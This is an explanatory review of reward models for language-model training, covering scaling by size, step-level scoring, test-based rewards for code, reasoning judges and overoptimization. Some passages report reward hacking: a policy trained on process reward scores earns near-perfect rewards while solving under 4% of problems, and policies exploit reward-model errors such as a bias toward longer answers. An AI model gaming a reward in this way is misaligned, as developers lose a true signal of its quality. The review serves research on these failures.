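The questions in RewardBench 2's Math domain range from school physics and geometry to university calculus, chemistry and combinatorics. In the tests by Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest with 81.1%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 75.0%. The best scalar models in their main table scored close to 70%. Among the general models used as judges, stronger models did not always score better. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 53.4%, nearly 28 points below the cheaper Flash model, and GPT-4.1 scored about seven points below GPT-4.1 mini. These gaps probably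 reflect how the models responded to the judging prompts more than their mathematical ability.

### What does size add?

The next table compares reward models of different sizes within the same series. The first two rows come from Malik and colleagues, the third from Liu and colleagues, the next two from *AceMath* and the last two from *CodeScaler*.

| Series | Test | Smaller | Larger | Gain per doubling |
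|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | RewardBench 2 Math | 61.7 (8B) | 69.9 (70B) | 2.6 |
| Tulu 3 SFT | RewardBench 2 Math | 57.9 (8B) | 67.8 (70B) | 3.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | PPE Correctness | 68.3 (0.6B) | 75.1 (8B) | 1.8 |
| AceMath | RewardMATH | 57.8 (7B) | 68.9 (72B) | 3.3 |
| AceMath | Best of 8 solutions | 67.4 (7B) | 69.5 (72B) | 0.6 |
| AceCodeRM | RM-Bench mathematics | 65.3 (7B) | 70.5 (32B) | 2.4 |
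| AceCodeRM | RM-Bench code | 66.9 (7B) | 72.1 (32B) | 2.4 |

Six of the seven gains are between 1.8 and 3.3 points per doubling. That is several times the effect of size on agreement with human voters, and close to the gain on general knowledge in the WorldPM experiment. No single row is conclusive. For example, RewardBench 2's Math domain has only 183 items, so each score there has a standard error of about 3.5 points. But accuracy rises with size in all seven rows, which come from four teams.

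In the best-of-8 test, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to each problem, and its score is the share of problems for which it picks a right one. The gain in that row looks small partly because the choice makes no difference when all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong. A perfect reward model would score only 77.2%, so the larger AceMath model closed about a fifth of the gap between the smaller model's score and that maximum.

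The average covers seven sets of problems, and the larger AceMath model's advantage over the smaller one also varied widely among them. It scored 6.2 points higher on university and school science questions and 3.1 higher on Minerva Math, which requires university-level scientific knowledge, but only 0.6 higher on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems on which the smaller model already scored 96.7%. In a separate experiment with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, reward models of every size improved on GSM8K as training went on. On the hardest sets, more training data hardly helped the smallest models, but the larger ones kept improving. Small models can apparently learn to check arithmetic from examples, but not the science needed to check harder solutions.

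A base model's skill at mathematics can matter more than its size. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is unusually good at mathematics, outscored both of their 70-billion-parameter models on the Math domain. The preference data made no consistent difference in that domain. Larger models don't always score higher within a series either. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model scored slightly lower than its 7-billion-parameter one on both RewardMATH and the best-of-8 test.

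*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) directly compares how well models solve and judge mathematics. It uses a chat model's confidence as the reward, without training a separate reward model. Across eight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, scores for solving MATH problems had a correlation of 0.83 with scores on RewardMATH. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.97. The larger models in these families are also generally better at mathematics, so the effect of skill can't be separated from the effect of size. The Qwen result separates them better, because the smaller model was the one that judged mathematics well.

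### Scoring every step

A single score for a whole solution doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. A process reward model scores each step, which could help a policy learn which part to change. To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores, usually by taking the last score, the lowest score or the product of all of them.

Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, and another has 0.75 for each of its four steps. The first ranks higher by last score (0.9 against 0.75), but the second ranks higher by lowest score (0.75 against 0.4), and their products are almost equal (0.31 and 0.32). The product also penalises longer solutions, since ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.60.

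The choice between using the last step's score and the product of all the step scores can have a large effect. In a test reported in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a strong mathematics model with 72 billion parameters wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a process reward model picked one. On one set of science and technology questions, the 8-billion-parameter process reward model RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral scored 67.1% with the last score and 83.4% with the product.

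Neither figure beats majority voting, which needs no reward model and takes the most common final answer among the eight solutions. Voting scored 84.9% on those questions. Over all seven sets it averaged 70.2%, while three open process reward models averaged between 66.6% and 69.4%, depending on the model and the rule. In the *AceMath* team's best-of-8 test, voting scored 65.0%, while two general-purpose scalar models from Skywork, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, scored 62.3% and 62.8%. The models that beat voting in that test were specialised in mathematics, and they included one process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which scored 66.2%.

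Results also depend heavily on the style of the solutions. The same process reward model scored 51.3% on RewardMATH, well ahead of the general-purpose models, but trailed them badly on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. *AceMath* suggests that this is because the human reference solutions in RewardBench leave out steps the model expects.

Developers also have to decide what makes a step good. They can label a step by whether it is correct or by its potential, meaning the chance that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right answer. They can estimate potential by having a model finish the solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A correct but useless step has low potential, while a wrong step can have high potential if the model is likely to correct it later.

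*DuaShepherd* (2025) combines the two kinds of score. Their correlation was 0.81 across a set of solutions to MATH problems but only 0.39 among the wrong solutions, so they are less alike than the overall figure suggests. Some right solutions also had low correctness scores, and the researchers think that newer models increasingly recover from their own errors. Punishing every wrong step would discourage a policy from making mistakes, but could also discourage it from trying an idea, finding the flaw and changing course.

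Scoring each step of a solution does not necessarily make a reward model harder to fool than giving a single score. *Reward Under Attack* reports that leading process reward models give high scores to text that merely sounds like careful reasoning. Rewording a correct solution barely changed its score, but the models often missed planted errors. When the researchers trained a policy on these scores, it earned almost perfect rewards while solving less than 4% of the problems. Process reward models are only slightly worse than majority voting at picking from eight ordinary solutions. They failed much more severely here because training could push the policy toward whatever the reward model scored wrongly.

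### When a program can check the answer

For problems with an answer key or a set of tests, a program can provide the reward in place of a reward model. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such rule-based rewards as highly reliable for mathematics. Adding a comment or a box does not make code with the wrong output pass a test.

A program that compares answers can mark a right solution wrong, for example because it doesn't recognise that 1/2 equals 0.5. To reduce this problem, *AceMath* used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to rank the solutions that the program had marked wrong. It took its training examples from the lowest-ranked ones, which are less likely to be right answers in an unusual format. This raised the finished 7-billion-parameter model's best-of-8 score by only 0.3 points compared with choosing the examples at random.

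Tests for code can miss bugs. When language models write the tests, they often fail to cover unusual inputs, so a faulty program can pass every test. *CodeScaler* reports that an 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 37.0% on four coding benchmarks after training against the carefully verified tests in DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 programming problems. It averaged 33.5% when trained instead against KodCode, a much larger collection whose tests were written by a language model.

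CodeScaler's developers wanted a reward model that could replace the tests. They took programs that a policy had written while training on DeepCoder, and paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. They also added programs written for the wrong problem as rejected answers. During reinforcement learning, a separate check gives a reward of zero to any answer without a single block of valid code. Other answers receive

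reward = ln(1 + e^r)

where r is the reward model's score. This is always positive, so even the worst valid program earns more than an invalid one.

The table shows each policy's average on the four benchmarks, before training and after training with each kind of reward.

| Training problems | Policy | Before | Tests | CodeScaler-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | 8B | 25.0 | 37.0 | 38.6 |
| DeepCoder | 14B | 31.8 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
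| KodCode | 8B | 25.0 | 33.5 | 35.3 |
| KodCode | 14B | 31.8 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| rStarCoder | 8B | 25.0 | 35.4 | 36.1 |
| rStarCoder | 14B | 31.8 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

CodeScaler beat the tests in all six comparisons, though sometimes by less than a point. The researchers credit its finer-grained scores. A test suite gives zero to both a program with one small error and a badly wrong one, while a reward model can score the first higher.

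Training with other reward models worked less well than training with the tests. On DeepCoder's problems, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 29.3% when trained with the Skywork model and 33.2% with AceCodeRM-7B. The check for valid code explains part of the difference. On LiveCodeBench, one of the four benchmarks, adding the check and the positive reward raised the score of the policy trained with the Skywork model from 18.5% to 20.7%, while the policy trained with CodeScaler reached 24.8%.

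Larger versions of CodeScaler trained better policies. On the same problems, policies trained with the versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters averaged 35.4%, 37.2% and 38.6%, and the 4-billion version already did as well as the tests. When the three versions picked the best of eight programs, the averages were 38.2%, 39.8% and 44.2%. Most of that improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, whereas most of the improvement on RM-Bench came between 1.7 and 4 billion. RM-Bench scores may therefore have levelled off because of the benchmark itself, rather than because extra size stopped helping.

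CodeScaler depends on tests more than the comparison suggests, because its training labels came from them. When it was trained on programs from KodCode, which has weaker tests, the resulting policy solved 11.6% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems, compared with 16.0% for the policy trained with the standard version. Treating programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as correct also made the reward model slightly worse. Developers still need good tests to train the reward model, but they can then use the reward model on problems that have no tests.

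To try this, the team added 20,000 new problems without tests to DeepCoder's 24,000. Training on DeepCoder alone raised the score 13.6 points over the untrained policy's, and training on the combined set raised it 14.6. The new problems therefore contributed only about one point, though the team presents the full 14.6-point gain as evidence of scaling without tests.

After training, a reward model can also choose among candidate programs when a user's problem has no tests. Another way to choose is to have a language model write tests, run every candidate and keep the one that passes the most. CodeScaler picked programs about as well as a system that does this, and took 0.31 seconds per problem instead of 3.20. On programs from the policy's training runs, it ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, and its top choice from each group was correct 79.8% of the time.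 Both figures may be higher than they would be on new problems, because those programs solved DeepCoder problems that CodeScaler had also trained on.

No answer key could exist for much of what people ask of an assistant. A program can confirm that a final answer is 42, but not that the explanation would help a confused student. It will also accept a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. A proof in ordinary language has no final number to check, so a person or a model has to read it. Liu and colleagues similarly say that preferences in general are often too complex for simple rules.

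Developers can also combine the two approaches by giving a language-model judge tools for checking answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested such a system on pairs from RewardMATH, each made up of the right solution to a problem and one of its nine wrong ones. The system beat judges without tools, by a wider margin than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs. This fits the idea that checking helps most when a solution's style doesn't reveal whether it is correct.

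## Does reasoning before scoring improve a reward model's judgement?

Reasoning before giving a verdict usually makes a reward model more accurate. The gains are largest on logic, mathematics and code, small on safety, and close to zero on questions that depend mainly on factual knowledge. A scalar model trained on enough good data can match a reasoning model on many tests and is far faster. Some teams have therefore built models that reason only when a quick judgement looks uncertain.

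### How a judge reaches its verdict

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, describe a family of generative reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model receives a prompt and two answers. Its instructions tell it to begin by sorting the task into one of two types:

- **Reasoning** covers mathematics, code and questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps. The model solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its own solution.
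- **Chat** covers everything else, including safety. The model writes criteria for this particular prompt, gives each one a percentage weight, explains the weights, and compares the answers on each criterion.

In both cases, the model quotes or summarises the answers as it evaluates them, and ends with "A" or "B".

In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and answer B explains seven. RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40% and correctly chose B. A version trained without examples of good judgements had no criterion for accuracy and chose A.

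However, not all of RM-R1's reasons were sound. It marked A down for listing vision loss, which sickle-cell disease can cause by damaging the retina. A correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasons, but written reasons let a developer find mistakes that a score alone would hide.

### Training on known labels

Chen and colleagues trained three of their six models in two stages. The other three started from models that had already learned to reason, and went through only the second stage, reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the models learned to imitate judgements of just under 9,000 preference pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these judgements, but about a quarter reached the wrong verdict, so OpenAI's o3 was given the correct verdicts and rewrote them.

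The second stage was reinforcement learning on about 64,000 pairs with known labels. The model writes seven judgements of each pair. A judgement earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. The algorithm then compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If five of the seven verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgement has an advantage of 0.63 and each wrong one −1.58. Training then makes the text of the right judgements more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If all seven verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, a judgement that reaches the right verdict through a false claim gets the same reward as a sound one.

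Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, skipped the imitation stage and used no human labels. They built 22,000 pairs of answers so that the better answer was known in advance. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected solution has a wrong final answer. For 17,000 questions from WildChat, a language model altered the question and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected one. RewardBench 2 uses much the same method for its Focus domain. Judges that read two answers together often favour the answer in one position, so the team trained on every pair in both orders.

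### Results by size

The table shows both families, with a small scalar model from Skywork for comparison. The fourth RM-R1 model starts from a version of Qwen already trained to reason on 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | – | – |
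| RM-R1 14B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | – | – |
| RM-R1 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | – | – |
| RM-R1 32B, from a reasoning model | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | – | – |
| J1 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | – | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| J1 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | – | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B, scalar | 90.3 | 78.7 | 78.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |

Within each model family, accuracy rises by roughly two to four points each time model size doubles. Chen and colleagues also argue that larger models gain more from learning to reason, based on a line through the results for three model sizes. The J1 results are mixed. Training added 7.2 points to the 70-billion-parameter model's score on PPE Correctness and 4.5 to the 8-billion-parameter model's, but on RM-Bench the smaller model gained more (19.4 points against 13.2). On the human votes in PPE Preference, training raised the larger model's score by only 0.4 points.

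The scalar model with 1.7 billion parameters averages 82.4% over the first three benchmarks, slightly more than either 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 model. Liu and colleagues trained the scalar model on 26 million curated pairs, so this comparison is better evidence about the effect of data than about the effect of reasoning.

In a more informative control experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same pairs to output only the verdict. It averaged 77.4%, compared with 81.2% for RM-R1. The gap was 0.5 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on RM-Bench and 7.1 on RMB. RM-R1 also had the imitation stage, but a model that went through that stage and then trained on verdicts alone averaged only 77.8%. Some of the gain may still come from the training method, because RM-R1 finished with reinforcement learning while the verdict-only models learned by imitation.

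### More judgements or a larger model?

A generative model can judge the same answers many times and combine the results. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) does this with DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes judging principles for a prompt and then critiques the answers. Its text and rewards vary between attempts. Voting over 32 attempts raised the model's average on four benchmarks from 69.9% to 71.0%.

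Some attempts contain poor principles or critiques, so the DeepSeek team trained a second, scalar reward model to predict whether each attempt was correct, and counted only the votes from the half it rated higher. The scores Liu and colleagues list for this version average 72.8%.

Voting helps only when the model is right more often than wrong on a given pair. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 31 attempts will be right about 87% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, that falls to about 13%. On the coding pairs in PPE Correctness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1% with one attempt and 50.8% with filtered voting, both about the same as guessing.

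Combining several judgements let the smaller DeepSeek-GRM nearly match a single judgement by DeepSeek-R1 on RewardBench, but not on PPE Correctness, which is harder. With filtered voting, DeepSeek-GRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, and Whitehouse and colleagues recorded 90.6% for DeepSeek-R1. On PPE Correctness, DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2%, compared with 76.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

The two J1 models allow a closer comparison, although they start from different releases of Llama. Over both parts of PPE, voting over 32 judgements raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 59.8% to 61.3%. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% with one judgement. If the judgements are equally long, the smaller model's 32 take nearly four times as much computation as the larger model's one.

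A generative model doesn't necessarily beat a scalar one of the same size. Whitehouse and colleagues list a scalar DeepSeek model with 27 billion parameters, trained on as many pairs as DeepSeek-GRM. The scalar model scored 67.5% on PPE, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 62.2% with one attempt and 65.2% with filtered voting.

### Which judgements benefit?

JudgeBench shows where reasoning helps most. It has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. Liu and colleagues compared their scalar models on it with several language models, including o3-mini, an OpenAI model whose users can set how much it reasons. The last column of the table is the average of the category scores, weighted by the number of pairs in each.

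| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Mean of categories | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 56.6 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 63.0 | 69.4 | 83.4 | 83.3 | 74.8 | 70.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62.3 | 86.7 | 85.7 | 92.9 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 86.2 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, scalar | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 78.6 |

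The scalar model's mean accuracy across categories falls between that of o3-mini at low effort and at medium effort. Over all pairs, it is more accurate than o3-mini at medium effort because it is strongest on knowledge, the largest category. Compared with o3-mini at high effort, it ranks 14 more knowledge pairs correctly, but 14 fewer reasoning pairs and nine fewer coding pairs. The two differ by one pair in mathematics.

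The three o3-mini rows are the best evidence here about the effect of reasoning, because they differ only in reasoning effort. From low to high effort, accuracy rose by 20 points on reasoning and 17 on coding, but by only four or five on mathematics and knowledge. A model can find a contradiction or a bug by checking carefully, but checking can't provide a fact it never learned.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained Qwen3 models on 20,000 pairs to judge in both a fast mode, where the verdict is the first token, and a slow mode, where the model reasons first. The table shows the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter model.

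| Test | Fast | Slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |
| JudgeBench reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | +19.0 |
| JudgeBench mathematics | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | +13.1 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 75.7 | 89.4 | +13.7 |
| RM-Bench code | 64.9 | 75.8 | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | +1.4 |

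In the 4-billion-parameter version, reasoning lowered accuracy on the knowledge pairs from 63.6% to 58.0%. Reasoning can also reverse correct verdicts in categories where it helps overall. Across 700 JudgeBench judgements by the larger model, the slow mode corrected 180 of the fast mode's errors but reversed 127 of its correct verdicts. Random variation in the written reasoning probably explains some of these changes.

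### Slow scores, changing verdicts and ties

The 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds per judgement in its fast mode and 27 seconds in its slow mode. Choosing the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament requires seven comparisons, which, run one after another, would take less than a second in the fast mode and more than three minutes in the slow mode.

Chen and colleagues point out that a developer can avoid much of this delay during reinforcement learning. The policy can generate its next batch of answers while the reward model judges the previous one, so each round takes only as long as the slower step, though the total computation stays the same.

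Judges that compare two answers can also change their verdict when the order of the answers changes. The 70-billion-parameter J1 model was right on about 73% of PPE Correctness pairs with each order, but on only 61.2% with both. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it. J1's published JudgeBench score of 60.0% counts a pair as correct only if the verdict is right in both orders, so it isn't comparable with scores from a single order.

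A generative model can avoid the problem by rating each answer separately. Whitehouse and colleagues trained versions of J1 to do this, with scores from 0 to 10. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for agents, with a score from 0 to 1 and a written critique of the agent's work.

Rating each answer separately often produces ties. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter J1 model gave both answers the same rating in 9.4% of pairs, and the larger model did so in 13.7%. The scale allows one decimal place, so the models evidently use only some of the available values. Ties count as errors, and they give a policy no signal favouring either answer. Averaging 32 ratings per answer raised the larger model's accuracy on PPE from 57.8% to 70.0%. This gain was far bigger than the pairwise version's gain from voting, probably because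 averaging breaks most of the ties.

### Reasoning only when the quick verdict is uncertain

Wu and colleagues combined their two modes to avoid paying for reasoning on easy pairs. The model starts in the fast mode, which gives a probability for "A" and one for "B". It goes on to reason only if it meets two conditions:

- The gap between the two probabilities is below a threshold, 0.642 for the 8-billion-parameter model.
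- The model gives relatively high probabilities to tokens other than "A" and "B", a sign that it is unsure what to write.

If "A" has a probability of 0.95 and "B" 0.05, the gap is 0.9 and the model returns "A" at once. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.4 and the model reasons, provided the second condition also holds. The system switches modes by adding the word "tie" to the prompt, which lets the model reuse its earlier processing of the question and answers.

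The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The "gap only" row drops the second condition. Tokens saved are measured relative to always reasoning and averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 | nearly all |
| Always slow | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 | 0% |
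| Hybrid, both conditions | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 | 22.5% |
| Hybrid, gap only | 91.6 | 87.2 | 73.4 | 84.1 | 41.0% |

The hybrid with both conditions is as accurate as reasoning every time and cuts the average time per judgement from 26.1 to 19.1 seconds. It made 5,687 judgements (38.9% of the total) in the fast mode and got 214 of them wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those 214.

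The hybrid saves the smallest share of tokens on the hardest judgements. It used 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, where the fast mode was rarely confident. Wu and colleagues prefer the rule with two conditions because it stays closest to the accuracy of constant reasoning. But using the gap alone saves nearly twice as many tokens and lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points on average, which many developers would consider a good trade.

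They also calculate that a perfect rule for choosing between the modes could reach 90.3% on JudgeBench. That figure overstates the room for improvement because it counts a pair as correct whenever either mode is right. Two independent coin flips would score 75% by the same standard.

Skywork's scalar model built on Qwen3 8B averages 83.2% on these three benchmarks, about a point less than the hybrid. It was trained on about 1,300 times as many pairs, but it scores answers without writing out any reasoning. Reasoning may be the easier way for a developer with little preference data to reach that accuracy, while collecting more data may be worthwhile for one who has to score millions of answers.

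*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces E-GRM, a model that measures uncertainty by sampling. It gives five short answers and accepts the most common one if at least four agree. Otherwise, it writes several chains of reasoning and a small scoring model picks the best. On MATH, 58% of problems needed no long reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 91.5% on RewardBench and 79.2% on RM-Bench, 0.1 points above RM-R1 on each.

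The evidence for E-GRM's savings is less reliable. Xue and colleagues report a 62% reduction in response time, but their measurements show a fall from 3.4 seconds to 2.2, or 35%. They also report the same accuracy on MATH, 78.4%, for a model with 7 billion parameters in one experiment and 14 billion in another. Their method is plausible, but these figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

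### Does reasoning improve judgements of refusals?

Reasoning seems to help less with safety than with mathematics or code. In Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the Safety score on RewardBench from 86.3% to 89.5%, and the gain on RM-Bench was smaller. There was less room for improvement on RM-Bench's safety pairs, since the model already scored 93.1% on them without reasoning. The model was also confident more often about safety than about any other RewardBench category, and the hybrid mode judged 53% of the safety pairs there without reasoning.

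A model that reasons well does not necessarily judge safety well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.4% on the Reasoning section of RewardBench but 86.4% on Safety, where ArmoRM, a much older scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.5%. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, Skywork's scalar model built on Qwen3 8B scored 96.5%, two points more than Wu and colleagues' model scored with reasoning.

Results from RM-R1 suggest that labelled examples matter more than written criteria. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 86.8% on RewardBench's Safety section before training. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt raised this to 89.7%, and telling the model to write criteria raised it to 90.8%, a further gain of about eight pairs out of 740. The training data included about 6,700 safety pairs, which could explain much of the first gain.

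A judge trained to imitate another model may also copy how that model judges refusals. Chen and colleagues noticed that o3 tended to prioritise helpfulness over safety, while Claude gave more weight to safety. Partly for this reason, they had Claude draft every judgement and used o3 only for corrections.

None of these scores shows whether reasoning reduces the preference for needless refusals, because each combines prompts that should be refused with prompts that should be answered. In principle, a judge that writes out its reasons could note that "kill" in the question about a Python process means stopping a program. It could also arrive at a far-fetched harmful reading of a harmless request. Running one model with and without reasoning on XSTest, and reporting accuracy separately for safe and unsafe prompts, would show which happens more often.

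## Do larger or more accurate reward models train better assistants?

Larger reward models usually train better policies, mainly because a policy can raise their scores further before its true quality starts to fall. Accuracy is a less reliable predictor of policy quality. Benchmark scores predict fairly well how useful a reward model will be for best-of-N, but above a modest level they predict very little about how well it will work for reinforcement learning. One reward model can improve a policy while another with nearly equal accuracy makes it collapse.

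### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring true quality throughout a training run takes more human judgements than most teams can collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell.

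One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter reward model, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 picked a passage about tornadoes. The small model scored it far above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the passage's gold score was −0.34. Best-of-30,000 picked a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so the experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a larger one, not from human judgment.

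To compare runs, the team needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the policy. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy gives every answer the same probability as the original and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. If d is the square root of this divergence and R is the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

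best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains diminish. Each method has its own values of α and β.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or about 150 samples per prompt, with a gain of 1. At 1,400 samples, the gain falls to 0.94. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak moves to about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25.

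Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. This supports the formula much more strongly than a close fit to the original data would.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a much higher divergence. When the team plotted gold score against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

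### What a larger reward model changes

In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. Small and large reward models therefore improve the policy at about the same rate early on, and the larger models' advantage appears later, when the smaller models' errors start to do more harm. In best-of-N, both coefficients changed with size, and β again fell.

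Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. The first is random noise. If a reward model's score is true quality plus an independent random error, selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. When both follow bell curves, the share of each extra point that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the errors have a quarter of the variance of quality, 80% of each point gained in the reward model's score is a gain in quality. Such noise slows the gains but never reverses them, so it cannot explain why the gold score falls.

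A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in the training data, the reward model learns to reward length, and the policy keeps making its answers longer well after the extra text stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to errors like this. If so, larger reward models hold up better because they are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

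More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Above that number they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on four times as many new comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference.

The team also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their combination of size and data. However, these models shared a design and a source of labels, and later experiments with more varied models gave a different result, so developers may need more than a good test set.

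A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The more capable policy did not exploit the reward model any sooner, though the team tried only two sizes. The usual penalty for drifting from the original policy worked no better than stopping training early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

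### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026, proposes one. The gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence the developer allows.

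The argument treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a bell curve. When n is large, the best of n draws lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers, which limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations. The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can't expect to beat the best of those 2M. The lower of the two limits applies.

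The formula implies that the possible gain grows very slowly with extra data. When data is the limit, going from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the possible gain by about 3%, and going from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 40%. The formula also implies that the divergence budget should grow with log M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

The theory describes the best possible use of the comparisons. Its limit levels off as the budget grows but never falls, so the theory doesn't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. That decline comes from the errors of actual reward models.

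To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

The square root of log M fitted these peaks closely at all three sizes, with R² values of 0.992, 0.989 and 0.972. Randomly reversing a third of the labels lowered R² to about 0.95 for the smallest model and 0.96 for the middle one. Growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted far worse, with R² values of 0.57 and 0.80 respectively for the smallest model with clean labels.

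Plain log M came much closer to matching the square root's fit. It reached 0.990 for the same model, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root. Statistical tests favoured the square root only for the two larger models with clean labels. The experiments are therefore good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The researchers selected or reweighted answers that an existing model had already written, so their results don't show a developer what would happen when training a policy. A developer would also want to know how much gold reward a larger reward model adds, but the researchers checked only whether the same formula fits each size.

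### Larger judges and better stories

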